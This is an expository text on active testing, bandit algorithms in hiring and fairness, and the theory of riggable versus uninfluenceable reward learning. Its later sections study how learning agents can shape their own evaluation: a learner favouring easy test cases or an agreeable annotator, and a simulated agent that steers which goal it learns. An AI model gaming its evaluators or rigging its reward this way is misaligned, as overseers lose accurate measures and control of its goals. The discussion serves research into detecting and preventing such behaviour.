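### Choosing cases for a test

After training, the bias no longer offsets overfitting, so a test on chosen cases needs the correction. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) uses the same weights to estimate a finished model's error from a few labels. Ideally, the tester would pick each case with probability proportional to its loss. If the losses of the N cases in the pool add up to S, a case with loss L then has probability L/S and weight S/(NL). Its weighted loss is S/N, the true average, whichever case is picked, so a single label would give the exact answer.

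Nobody knows the losses before the labels arrive, so a second model, the surrogate, predicts them. The model under test can act as its own surrogate, but this is risky. When an image classifier trained on only 250 pictures of clothing selected test cases by its own uncertainty, the estimate was less precise than with random selection. Kossen and colleagues suspect that the classifier estimated its uncertainty poorly. A random forest, a simpler kind of model, worked best as the surrogate because it made different mistakes. In larger experiments with groups of neural networks as surrogates, active testing needed about a quarter of the usual labels on two image datasets and about half on a harder one.

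Some examples are more useful for testing a model than for training it. A scan on which experts split evenly is of little use for training, but the model will be wrong on about half of such scans, and the test has to include those errors. Neyman allocation, a classical rule for dividing labels between groups, gives each group a share proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its losses. With 100 scans and 28 labels, that means labelling about 18 easy scans and 10 hard ones, whereas the learner chose about 8 and 20. The resulting estimate would have a standard error of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for a random selection of 28 and 6 for the learner's own selection with weights.

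With large language models, choosing which labels to request can itself take a lot of computation. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reduces this computation while keeping the estimates accurate, and adds a running check on how well the test is working. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses an approximation to Neyman's rule and requires the estimate to stay unbiased for the full pool of test cases.

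### Queried labels and pseudo-labels

The oracle's answers can contradict the model's predictions, which pseudo-labels cannot do. Suppose the engineer has tested only the thinnest steel sample, which failed, and the thickest, which passed. The model places the boundary halfway and predicts that samples 501 and above would pass, when in fact samples 301 and above would. If the model labels the remaining samples itself, it marks 200 good samples as failures, and retraining on these labels puts the boundary at 501 every time. Testing sample 500 would reveal the mistake, because the sample would pass.

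Rodemann and colleagues write a queried label as a function of the example alone, and a pseudo-label as a function of both the example and the model's parameters. Self-learning on rejected loan applicants uses pseudo-labels, as does training a language model on the majority vote among its own answers.

They prove that, with either kind of label, training converges, meaning that the parameters and the training data both stop changing, if the learner removes old examples as well as adding new ones, the labels are probabilities, and the selection is either randomised or regularised. If the learner only added examples, its dataset would grow forever. A small change in the model could flip a label from "fail" to "pass", but would only move a probability from, say, 49% to 51%. Random selection has a similar smoothing effect because each example's chance of being selected shifts gradually as the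 model changes. Regularisation does too, by adding a term to the selection rule that prevents a small change in the model from causing a large change in the choice of example.

The proof also requires a smooth, strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally do not have. Let β be the maximum rate at which the slope of the loss can change, and let γ be the minimum curvature of the loss. The proof then allows a change in the model and data to alter the next dataset by at most 1/(1 + β/γ) times as much. If β is four times γ, the limit is one fifth. Under these conditions, successive changes shrink and the process settles.

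An oracle that answers only "pass" or "fail" does not meet the condition on labels, so the convergence guarantee does not cover ordinary active learning, which may still converge anyway. Self-training with probabilities can meet all the conditions and still settle on the wrong boundary. Convergence shows only that a learner's data and parameters have become stable, not that its labels are right.

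### A biased measurement and an incentive to bias it

The learner that queried 28 scans measured its error as 30%, but its true error was 12%. This measurement is biased, but it is not evaluator shaping. The learner chose hard scans because their labels were informative, which made its model look worse. If the learner were scored on the scans it chose, it would have a reason to choose easy ones. The same model would show an error of 5% if tested only on easy scans.

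Rodemann and colleagues distinguish a point of convergence from an optimal combination of model and data. At a point of convergence, the model is the best fit to the data that its own choices produce. The optimal combination has the lowest loss of all those the learner could bring about. A learner that searched for this optimum would lower its loss by steering its sample towards examples that are easy to fit. An ordinary active learner, like a model under ordinary retraining, does not try to lower its loss this way.

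A designer can create the incentive to pick easy cases by choosing the wrong reward. In *CAAL*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) use a bandit algorithm to choose between two query strategies after each batch of labels. The reward is the model's improvement on a control group of randomly selected cases. They argue that every active learner needs such a group to measure performance. With batches of ten or more, the method beat an earlier adaptive method on four small datasets, though on two of them the better single strategy beat both. If the reward had been accuracy on the batch just labelled, the bandit would have favoured whichever strategy picked easy cases. In the example with 100 scans, an easy batch would show 95% accuracy and a hard one 60%.

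Importance weighting removes much of this incentive. As long as every scan has some chance of selection, the weighted error averages 12% whichever scans the learner prefers. But the correction fails if the learner can give some scans no chance of selection. Farquhar and colleagues show that the estimate is then too low by the total loss on the excluded cases divided by the size of the pool. A learner that never tested the 20 hard scans would miss 8 errors and estimate its error rate at 4%, even with correct weights on the other scans.

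A pass mark also weakens the protection, because the learner can then gain from an imprecise test. Suppose the model passes if its estimated error is below 10%. Under the original query probabilities, the test includes all 8 errors on hard scans but has a 66% chance of missing all 4 errors on easy ones. If it misses them, the estimate is 8% and the model passes. If the test instead used 28 scans picked at random, the same model would pass only 29% of the time. A tester can prevent this by setting the query probabilities, or at least a minimum for them, independently of the learner. Kossen and colleagues use such a minimum to keep any single weight from becoming too large.

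### Choosing who supplies the labels

The learner may also be able to choose its annotators, the people who supply the labels. Suppose a model has marked 100 comments as harmless, and two annotators can check them. Anna would call 10 of the comments harmful, and Ben would call 2 harmful. If the platform measures accuracy by agreement with the annotator, the model scores 90% with Anna and 98% with Ben. If the model sends every comment to Ben because he usually agrees with it, that is evaluator shaping, and its score is 8 percentage points higher than it would be with Anna even though its classifications are the same. If the model then trains on Ben's answers, it learns his standard for what counts as harmful.

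Weighting the comments cannot correct this because the test already includes all 100, so the weights have to apply to the annotators. Suppose the platform wants Anna and Ben to count equally, but the learner sends each comment to Anna with probability 0.1 and to Ben with probability 0.9. The raw agreement averages 97.2%. Giving each of Anna's answers a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each of Ben's a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 changes the average to 94%, midway between their separate scores. If the learner never asks Anna, no weighting can recover her judgments.

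There can be good reasons to prefer one annotator. If only Anna reads Welsh, the learner should send her the Welsh comments. The platform can check an annotator's competence on comments whose labels other people have already settled. Ranking annotators by how often they agree with the model may also pick out competent people where the model is right, but it removes the people who could have corrected the model where it is wrong.

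## Bandit algorithms in hiring: interviewing people to learn about them

Designers usually score an active learner after it has collected its labels, so a badly chosen query wastes little more than one label. An employer's results, however, count while it is still learning. A firm learns something from each interview about the kind of applicant it chose, but the interview also uses staff time that could have gone to interviewing an applicant with better prospects.

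Statisticians call this a *bandit problem*, after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with different average payouts, doesn't know the averages, and sees only what the machine just played pays out. Each option is an *arm*, and its payout is the reward. *Regret* is the expected amount the gambler loses by not playing the best machine every time. If μ* is the average reward of the best arm and μ(aₜ) is that of the arm chosen at turn t, the regret after T turns is the expected value of

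Σ [μ* − μ(aₜ)], summed over turns 1 to T.

Suppose a firm hires, on average, 15% of the applicants it interviews from one group and 10% from another. Every 100 interviews in the second group then add an average of five missed hires to its regret. The firm can't calculate its regret because it doesn't know the true rates, but theorists can use regret to compare rules for choosing whom to interview.

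### Greedy rules and optimistic ones

Suppose a firm has interviewed 1,000 economics graduates and hired 100, and has interviewed 20 theatre graduates and hired one. The rates so far are 10% and 5%. A greedy rule always picks the group with the higher rate, so it will interview only economics graduates unless the economics rate drops below 5%, and the firm will never learn whether the first 20 theatre graduates were unlucky. They may well have been, since even if the true rate for theatre graduates were 15%, 20 interviews would produce one hire or none about 18% of the time.

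Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, model a labour market of firms that choose this way. The firms rarely hire minority workers, so they rarely get the evidence that would correct an underestimate of them. Even when the minority is only slightly smaller than the majority, the underestimate often becomes permanent.

The *upper confidence bound* rule, or UCB, ranks the groups by an optimistic estimate instead:

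mean + √(2 ln t / n),

where the mean is the group's hiring rate so far, n is the number of interviews in that group, t is the total number of interviews and ln is the natural logarithm. For the economists this gives 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22. For the theatre graduates it gives 0.05 + 0.83 = 0.88, so the next interview goes to a theatre graduate.

The square root is a margin for error. For a given n, the chance that a group's true rate lies above its bound is at most 1/t⁴. The margin shrinks as the firm interviews more people from the group and grows very slowly while it interviews others, so the firm never stops interviewing a group for good. If theatre graduates' true rate is 5%, the firm will interview about 480 more of them before their bound falls to the economists' level, and will make about 24 fewer hires than if it had interviewed economists instead. If their true rate is 15%, those interviews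 will lead to more hires than interviewing economists would have.

*Thompson sampling* explores by making random draws. It keeps a probability distribution over each group's true rate, draws one rate from each distribution, and picks the group with the higher draw. If the firm began by treating every rate as equally likely, a theatre graduate would get the next interview about 36% of the time. Thompson sampling explores less as evidence accumulates, unlike a lender that approves random applicants at a rate set in advance.

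### An exploring algorithm for résumés

Real applicants differ in many ways at once. In a *contextual bandit* problem, the learner sees some features of each case, called the context, before it chooses. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) treats résumé screening this way. The résumé is the context, the choice is whether to interview, and the reward is a hire.

The study used 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company between January 2016 and April 2019, for jobs in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. The firm's recruiters screened applicants without meeting them and rejected about 95%. Roughly one interview in ten led to a hire. Black and Hispanic candidates made up 13% of applicants but less than 5% of hires.

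Li and colleagues compared two algorithms. One uses supervised learning, which fits a model to labelled examples. The model is a logistic regression that predicts whether the firm would hire an applicant after an interview, trained on the 2,617 people the firm had interviewed in 2016 and 2017. Its AUC was 0.64, so it was only moderately good at separating the interviewees the firm hired from the others. The algorithm then screened the 39,947 later applications in batches of 100, choosing as many people as the recruiters had, and retrained the model after each batch. It applies the greedy rule with many features instead of one.

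The exploring algorithm is a version of UCB. It starts from the same prediction and adds a bonus for unfamiliar applicants:

score = predicted chance of a hire + 1.96 × √[(x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)].

Here x is the applicant's list of features, x̄ is the average list, and V measures how much the features vary in the training data. Suppose the only feature were a theatre degree and 5% of the 2,617 interviewees had one. An applicant with the degree would get a bonus of 17 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for an applicant without it.

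| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hires per 100 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10 |
| Supervised algorithm | 4.2% | 41% | 32 (estimate) |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 38% | 27 (estimate) |

Black and Hispanic applicants gained under the exploring algorithm because their features were rarer in the data, although it was not designed to increase diversity. The Asian share of interviewees fell from 57% to 43%. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data, the Black and Hispanic share was 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, and the estimated yield fell slightly. The Asian share rose to 63%, because being Asian was a very common trait in the data and, with it removed, Asian applicants with unusual education or work histories got larger exploration bonuses.

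Li and colleagues also tried the supervised algorithm with a quota that matched the interviewees to the applicant pool. The estimated yield was only about 10%. They attribute the low yield to timing, because the quota required about one Black or Hispanic interviewee in every batch, whether the batch contained several strong candidates or none.

### Outcomes for people the firm never interviewed

The recruiters' yield in the table is a count, but the algorithms' yields are estimates because the algorithms chose many people whom the firm had turned away without an interview. Li and colleagues estimated these yields by reweighting the people the firm did interview, much as lenders reweight accepted borrowers.

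Everyone the algorithms picked had some estimated chance of being interviewed by the recruiters, as the method requires. But the method fails if the recruiters picked people for promising qualities that are missing from the data. For example, the recruiters could see the name of a university, while the data recorded only its rank.

Such hidden selection could be tested for because the firm assigned applicants to screeners at random, and some screeners were much more lenient than others. If screeners could spot hidden strengths, the few applicants whom strict screeners let through should have done better at interview than those whom lenient screeners let through, but they did not.

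Other comparisons avoid reweighting. Li and colleagues ranked the people the firm had interviewed by each algorithm and by a model of the recruiters' preferences, then took the top quarter of each ranking. The firm had hired 20.3% of those in only the exploring algorithm's top quarter and 6.5% of those in only the recruiter model's. When the supervised algorithm was compared with the recruiter model, the figures were 17.8% and 6.8%.

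This comparison leaves out everyone the recruiters rejected, so Li and colleagues also looked at borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they drew a lenient screener. The firm hired 8.5% of those with above-median scores from the exploring algorithm and 6.3% of those with lower scores. For the supervised algorithm, the rates were 8.5% and 5.6%. Both gaps are small relative to their standard errors. This test relies on the fewest assumptions about the recruiters, but it provides the study's weakest evidence that the algorithms choose better.

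At the estimated yield of 27%, the same 2,275 interviews would have led to about 610 hires instead of about 230. The firm may not have had that many jobs to fill, in which case its gain might have been fewer interviews per hire. The labels also depend on managers' judgment, so if managers undervalue some group, the labels contain that bias. Li and colleagues therefore present their results as improvements by the firm's own criteria. Among the few hires with performance data, those the recruiters preferred tended to get worse ratings, while those the exploring algorithm scored highly tended to get more promotions.

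The study provides less evidence about whether exploration is worthwhile. Neither algorithm showed signs of learning over the 16 months. They ran on old records, so they could learn only from people whom the recruiters had also interviewed. If the exploring algorithm chose 50 theatre graduates and the firm had interviewed five of them, the algorithm got only five outcomes to learn from. The supervised algorithm had the higher estimated yield overall, though the two were almost equal by the end of the period.

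Li and colleagues therefore simulated a steady rise in the quality of Black applicants, until the firm would have hired every one of them. The exploring algorithm detected this change much sooner than the supervised one, which rarely interviewed Black applicants. In simulations where a minority group's quality fell, the exploring algorithm sharply cut its interviews with that group, which a quota would have prevented.

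### Recording the probability of each choice

Li and colleagues had to estimate each applicant's chance of an interview. A firm that chooses partly at random can record that chance at the time, and anyone with the log can then estimate how a different rule would have done. This is *off-policy evaluation*. Let pₜ be the recorded probability of the choice made at turn t, rₜ its reward, and π(aₜ) the probability that the other rule would have made the same choice. The estimated average reward of the other rule is

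(1/T) Σ [π(aₜ)/pₜ] rₜ.

If the other rule would make some choice twice as often, its rewards count double. An active learner's importance weights work the same way.

The weights matter because a bandit algorithm changes its probabilities over time, and other conditions can change too. Suppose a firm has 1,000 interview slots a month. In January its algorithm gives each slot to an economist with probability 80% and to a theatre graduate with probability 20%, and in February it swaps the probabilities. The firm also slows its hiring in February, so the share of interviewed economists it hires drops from 10% to 4%, and the share of theatre graduates from 15% to 6%. Over both months, with the slots divided as expected, it hires 88 of 1,000 economists and 78 of 1,000 theatre graduates, so the economists look better even though they had the lower hiring rate in each month.

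To estimate the result of interviewing only economists, an auditor counts each January hire of an economist 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each February hire 1/0.2 = 5 times. The estimate is (80 × 1.25 + 8 × 5)/2,000 = 7%. The same calculation for theatre graduates gives (30 × 5 + 48 × 1.25)/2,000 = 10.5%, which correctly ranks theatre graduates above economists. The auditor doesn't need access to the algorithm and can test rules the firm never used.

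The check assumes that the old rule had some chance of making every choice the new rule would make. The basic UCB rule fails this condition because, apart from ties, it picks one option with certainty. Thompson sampling meets it, but very small probabilities make the estimate unstable. A hire that had a 1% chance counts 100 times, which adds five percentage points to an average over 2,000 slots.

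The log must also record the actual probability of each decision. In the South African lending experiment, branch staff turned down 47% of the applicants the program had selected, so the program's own probabilities would have overstated the chance of a loan. Finally, the outcome of choosing a candidate must not depend on which rule made the choice. That is doubtful if the firm has only 200 vacancies, because a rule that finds twice as many good candidates can't double the number of hires.

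### Who bears the cost of exploring

An exploring algorithm chooses some people partly for what the firm will learn about others, and one objection is that this uses them for the system's benefit. The objection applies less when an interview informs a decision about the same person. For example, *Making the Cut* (Schumann, Lang and colleagues, 2019) treats each applicant as an arm and uses a bandit algorithm to decide who should go on from résumé screening to a more expensive and more informative interview. In the study by Li and colleagues, by contrast, a theatre graduate gets an exploration bonus because interviewing them will help the firm judge later theatre graduates.

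*The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) called for more work on the ethics of exploration, and gave lending and sequential drug trials as examples of bandit problems. The ethical conflict is clearest in medicine, where exploration can mean giving a patient the worse drug to benefit later patients. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) points out that exploration is at odds with a doctor's duty to treat each patient as well as possible.

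When a firm explores by interviewing applicants, those it interviews usually gain an opportunity. The firm spends staff time, and the applicants spend some time preparing. Because the number of interviews is limited, the main losers are applicants with familiar backgrounds. Exploring by employing people can be riskier for the applicants being tried out. Yang and colleagues suggest internships and short contracts as a cheaper way for an employer to learn about applicants it would otherwise reject, but someone who leaves a secure job for a three-month trial may lose a great deal.

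*Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) shows that minimising total regret can place the whole burden of exploration on one group. Suppose doctors need 100 trials to establish that a new drug cures only 50% of patients. Patients in group A could instead take a drug that cures 60%, and patients in group B one that cures 80%. Running all the trials on group A means 10 fewer cures, and running them on group B means 30 fewer. The rule with the least regret therefore experiments only on group A, which already has the worse treatment, and group B learns the result without taking part in any trials. Baek and Farias prove that under broad conditions every rule with the lowest possible long-run regret, including a standard form of UCB, leaves some group with no benefit from the shared information.

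Their alternative comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining. It calculates how much smaller each group's loss is than if the group had learned alone, and maximises the product of these savings. If group A undergoes *a* of the 100 trials, it saves 0.1 × (100 − *a*) cures and group B saves 0.3 × *a*. The product is largest when *a* is 50, so each group undergoes half the trials, and the total loss rises from 10 cures to 20. In a case study of warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies up to tenfold between patients, however, Baek and Farias evened out the benefits across racial and age groups with only a small increase in total regret.

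Another idea of fairness, *meritocratic* fairness, concerns the people competing to be chosen, and requires that a worse option never have a higher chance of selection than a better one. An economist could complain that UCB breaks this rule by preferring a group with a 5% record to one with a 10% record, but a record of 20 interviews is too short to show which group is better. If the theatre graduates' true rate is 15%, the greedy rule favours the worse option and will keep doing so. The economist's complaint gets stronger as evidence comes in, so the bonus should shrink.

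Refusing to explore therefore also harms people, because firms keep rejecting them on thin evidence. Komiyama and Noda recommend temporary remedies, either a subsidy for hiring minority workers or the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate. But this argument supports an interview far better than it supports a risky treatment or a loan that might ruin the borrower. A hospital could learn a lot by withholding a good drug from patients without their consent, but those patients would have reason to complain however useful the results were. Whether exploration is acceptable also depends on how much the person stands to lose, whether they agreed, and whether the firm or hospital could have learned the same thing with less harm to them.

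### The scoring rule stays fixed

All these calculations assume that trying an arm reveals its payoff without changing how payoffs are scored. In the model Baek and Farias use, the rewards from an arm are independent draws from the same distribution, however often the learner tries it. The firm would learn more about the hiring rate of theatre graduates by interviewing fifty more of them, but the interviews would not change that rate.

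The firm in *Hiring as Exploration* comes fairly close to this. Its hiring teams grade candidates on a set rubric that covers technical skills, communication and cultural fit, and then vote. The screening algorithm decides only which candidates they interview. If it could also choose the interviewers, it could raise its yield and lower its measured regret by sending everyone to the most generous ones, without finding better applicants.

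The assumption can also fail when nobody is gaming the score. An arm may change the person who rates it, as when a news story alters what its reader will enjoy next. Interviewers who have met fifty theatre graduates may likewise change their view of what counts as cultural fit. They may be right to do so, but the firm could then no longer compare scores from the first and fiftieth interviews, because the same candidate would get a different score in each.

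## Asking which goal to pursue: a formal test for influence on the standard

An employer that uses a bandit algorithm decides in advance what counts as success, such as a hire. Some systems also have to learn what counts as success. In *reinforcement learning*, a system called an agent takes actions, a reward function scores the results, and the agent learns to earn more reward. Good reward functions are hard to write because agents often find ways to score highly without doing what the designer wanted. Many researchers therefore have the agent learn its reward function from people, who demonstrate the task, answer questions about it or rate the agent's attempts.

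An agent that learns its reward function while maximising reward can gain a lot from getting one answer rather than another, because some answers lead to easier goals. It has no such incentive if it finishes learning before it starts to maximise reward. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives two conditions for telling whether an agent that does both at once is discovering its goal or choosing it. The reward function is the standard the agent is judged by, so an agent that chooses an easy one is shaping its evaluator.

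### A child asks for career advice

Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who does not know whether to become a banker or a doctor. Banking is the easier goal. The child will get a reward of 10 if its goal turns out to be banking and 1 if medicine. It asks one parent and adopts whichever career that parent names.

Let h be a complete history, the list of everything the agent did and observed, such as "asked the mother, heard 'banker'". A reward function R gives every complete history a number. A *reward-learning process*, ρ, gives every reward function a probability once the history is complete:

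P(R | h, ρ).

When the child hears "banker", the process gives banking a probability of 1, and when the child hears "doctor", it gives medicine a probability of 1, whichever parent spoke. The definition is so broad that it would also cover a child who writes "banker" on a piece of paper and then reads it.

The environment, μ, determines what each parent would say. Each parent would give one of two answers, so there are four possible environments. The prior, ξ, is the probability the child assigns to each environment before it asks anyone.

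The process is *uninfluenceable* if there is a rule η that links each environment to a goal (or to a probability for each goal) in such a way that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ), summed over the environments μ.

The last factor is what the child believes about its environment after history h. The equation therefore means that the goal depends only on the environment, and the child's questions can only help it find out which environment it is in.

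The second condition is weaker. Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities, and let a policy π be a rule for choosing actions. The process is *unriggable* if

Σ P(h | π, ξ) e(h), summed over complete histories h,

is the same for every policy, and if this remains true from any point partway through a history. In words, the agent can't change what its goal will be on average. If it can, the process is *riggable*. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

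### The same question in three families

In the first family, the child knows that its parents agree on a career but not which one, and considers both equally likely. The process is uninfluenceable because the rule η assigns banking to the world where both parents would say "banker" and medicine to the other, and the child can learn from either parent which world it lives in. The expected reward is (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 whichever parent it asks.

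In the second, all four pairs of answers are equally likely. Each parent has a 50% chance of saying "banker", so the expected reward is again 5.5 and the process is unriggable. But it is influenceable. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's goal is certain to be banking if it asks the mother and medicine if it asks the father, and no rule can assign both goals to the same world with certainty.

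In the third family, the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The process is riggable, because the child gets a reward of 10 by asking the mother and 1 by asking the father. The child learns nothing from the answer, and its choice of which parent to ask determines its career.

The process is riggable in the third family because the child knows who will say what. If it knew only that its parents disagreed, it would consider each equally likely to say "banker", and the process would be unriggable. The process can be riggable even if the child is unsure what each parent will say. If the mother had a 70% chance of saying "banker" and the father a 40% chance, the child could expect 7.3 from asking her and 4.6 from asking him. The child follows the same rule in every family, so whether a process is riggable depends on the agent's beliefs as well as the rule.

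### Why evidence cannot push a belief in a chosen direction

In the first family, the child gives banking a probability of 50% before it asks. Afterwards the probability will be either 100% or 0%, with equal chance, so its expected value is still 50%. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is a *martingale*.

When actions only reveal facts, the agent's beliefs form a martingale, meaning that its expected belief after acting equals its belief before. For a given action, multiplying the probability of an observation by the belief in a world after that observation gives the joint probability of the two. Summing over all possible observations gives the probability of the world. This equals the agent's belief before it acted, because its choice of action tells it nothing about which world it is in. If the goal depends only on the world, the agent's expected belief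 about the goal also stays the same. Asking changes the child's belief a lot and keeping quiet leaves it unchanged, but the child cannot expect either choice to shift its belief towards banking.

The same arithmetic applies to a lender. Suppose an evaluator believes that the default risk of some group of applicants is either 10% or 30%, with equal probability, so its estimate is 20%. The lender makes one loan. If the borrower defaults, the evaluator will consider the 30% risk three times as likely as the 10% risk, and its estimate will rise to 25%. If the borrower repays, the estimate will fall to 18.75%. The expected estimate after the loan is 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 18.75% = 20%, the same as before, so the loan provides information without raising or lowering the estimate on average.

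Now suppose the lender hides half of all defaults by refinancing them, and the evaluator doesn't know. The chance of a recorded default falls to 10%, and the average estimate after the loan is 0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 18.75% = 19.4%. The lender can predict before making any loan that the estimate will fall on average. The effect of one loan is small, but it accumulates. If the true risk is 30%, a hundred loans will produce about 15 recorded defaults, and the evaluator will then consider a risk of 10% about 130 times as likely as one of 30%.

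An evaluator that accounted for the hiding would give less weight to recorded repayments. One repayment would lower its estimate only to 19.44%, and its average estimate would return to 20%. The evaluator would learn less from each loan, but the lender could no longer move the estimate in its own favour.

However, a lender can predictably lower the estimate without hiding defaults. If an honest lender knows the true risk is 10%, the chance of a recorded default is also 10%, and the average estimate is again 19.4%. Under the definition, both lenders face a riggable process, because each can expect to lower the estimate by making loans. An auditor would have to check the actual payments to distinguish the honest lender, which moves the estimate towards the true risk, from the other, which moves it below the true risk.

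### What a simulated agent did

Armstrong and colleagues simulated the career example on a 4-by-3 grid. The agent starts with the father one square to its west, the mother two squares to its east, money one square to its north and a stethoscope one square to its south. The money is worth 10 if the goal is banking, the stethoscope is worth 1 if the goal is medicine, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1 under either goal. The first parent the agent visits settles its goal. An agent that visits neither keeps an equal mixture of the two goals, so it values the money at 5 and the stethoscope at 0.5.

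They compared this ordinary agent with a *counterfactual* agent, whose goal is what the mother would say if asked, whether or not the agent visits her. They scored both agents using the mother's answer as the correct goal. Both agents used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates by trial and error how much reward each action leads to from each position.

In the table, the nominal value is the ordinary agent's expected reward under its own process, and the true value is its expected reward under the mother's goal.

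| What the agent knows about the answers | What the ordinary agent does | Nominal value | True value | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
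| Parents agree, answer unknown | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say "banker", the ordinary agent walks to her and back before taking the money. It takes five steps in total and earns a reward of 9.5, while the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money and earns 9.9. The ordinary agent visits her because the money is worth 10 to it after she has spoken and only 5 before, even though it gains no information from the visit.

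When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoids them and takes the money, which it values at 5, losing 0.1 for the step. The money is worthless under the goal that either parent would have given it, so by that goal the agent has only lost 0.1. The choice between the parents makes no difference, and the process is riggable because the agent can decline to ask.

When all four pairs are equally likely, the agent asks the father because he is closer. Half the time the parents agree, and the agent earns 5.2 on average. When they disagree, it fetches the wrong object and ends up with −0.3, so its overall average is 2.45. That loss depends on treating the mother as the authority. If the designers had chosen the father, the same behaviour would have earned 5.2. The agent chose whose goal to serve by the length of the walk, not by which goal would be easier, since both parents were equally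 likely to say "doctor".

Anyone can work out these values by counting steps. The simulation shows that an ordinary learning algorithm comes to ask the pointless question and avoid the other by itself, although the researchers built nothing into it to encourage manipulation. The simulation is weaker evidence about larger systems, because the agent had only twelve squares to explore and could practise the same short episode repeatedly.

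### Passing the average test by losing at chess

An agent can leave the average goal unchanged and still reverse its goal every time. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin flip decides which side an agent plays in chess. On heads, the agent plays white and gets a reward if white wins. On tails, it plays black and gets a reward if white does not win. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides.

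The probability that the agent will be rewarded for a white win is 50% with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, an agent playing white is rewarded if white does not win, and an agent playing black is rewarded if white wins. Losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one. If the agent wins half of its games when it tries to win and loses 99% when it tries to lose, the swap raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.99, assuming there are no draws.

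The gain comes from matching the goal to the situation. The average test adds up the goals over heads and tails, regardless of which goal the agent has after each. The swap changes the goal after both heads and tails, but the two changes cancel in the total. In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggests a comparison with medical trials, in which a treatment can have no effect on average but large effects on individuals. For example, a drug that cured half the patients and made the other half ill might leave the total number of sick people unchanged. Unriggability is like requiring the average effect to be zero, while uninfluenceability is like requiring that the drug have no effect on any patient.

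### Giving up reward under every goal

Riggable processes allow a worse kind of behaviour, in which the child chooses an action that scores lower under both of the goals it might end up with. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point whatever its goal turns out to be. In the third family, where the answers are known, the child will still ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. Judged by the banking goal, asking the father would have scored 10 instead of 9, and judged by the medical goal, 1 instead of 0.

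Armstrong and colleagues say that one policy *sacrifices reward with certainty* to another if its best possible outcome is worse than the other's worst possible outcome, according to every reward function the process could produce. They prove that an agent that maximises expected reward never chooses such a policy if its process is unriggable. For each goal, there is a threshold between the worse policy's best outcome and the better policy's worst outcome. The better policy's expected reward is above the average threshold, and the worse policy's is below it. In an unriggable process, the average goal is the same under both policies, so the average threshold is too, and the agent must prefer the better policy. In a riggable process, the averages can differ, and a move to an easier goal can more than make up for the loss.

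In the other direction, they prove that if a process is riggable, its reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another and preserves weighted averages, so a half-and-half mixture of two goals becomes a half-and-half mixture of their replacements. Subtracting 1 point for asking the mother is one such relabelling. The structure of a riggable process therefore offers no protection, and a small change to the rewards may be enough to cause the problem. The theorem does not imply that every riggable agent will harm itself, since the original child, who could ask the mother without a penalty, gave up no reward.

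The abstract of *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* also claims that an unriggable process is uninfluenceable if the set of possible environments is large enough. The theorem itself shows only that, for any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same probabilities for every observation and the same average reward function after every history. The same behavior is optimal under both, but the individual goals may be very different.

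For the second family, the construction replaces the goal in the world where both parents say "banker" with 1.5 times the banking reward minus half the medical reward, which comes to 14.5. If both say "doctor", the goal is the reverse mixture, worth −3.5, and if they disagree, it is half of each, worth 5.5. A child who hears "banker" from one parent then expects (14.5 + 5.5)/2 = 10, and one who hears "doctor" expects (−3.5 + 5.5)/2 = 1. These expectations are the same as before, but no parent had the new goals in mind. The theorem also covers the chess process, so that process has an uninfluenceable version in which the best policy is still to swap the rewards and lose. Being uninfluenceable therefore protects a designer only if η links each world to the goal the designer meant.

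### Asking what the answer would have been

Armstrong and colleagues describe a remedy that works for any reward-learning process. If an agent is told to maximise the reward function that someone will write down and seal in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the message itself, so the process is riggable. If the envelope was sealed an hour ago, the agent can only try to find out what is in it. The remedy is to have the instruction refer to what someone *would have* written in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it will learn nothing from that message about what would otherwise have been there.

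To apply this generally, the designer picks a default policy π and defines the goal in each environment as the one the agent would have learned by following it:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) P(R | h, ρ), summed over complete histories h.

The right-hand side depends on the environment and the default policy, not on the agent's actual behaviour, so the resulting process is uninfluenceable even if the original was riggable. In the simulation, the default policy was to walk three squares east, which takes the agent to the mother, so the goal became whatever she would have said.

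The default has to be chosen well. If it had been to walk straight into a wall without asking anybody, the process would still have been uninfluenceable, but the goal would have stayed an equal mixture of banking and medicine, and the agent would have taken the money whatever the parents wanted. Even with the better default, the counterfactual agent had to walk further to reach the right parent, so it earned 5.0 when all four pairs were equally likely, compared with the ordinary agent's nominal 5.2.

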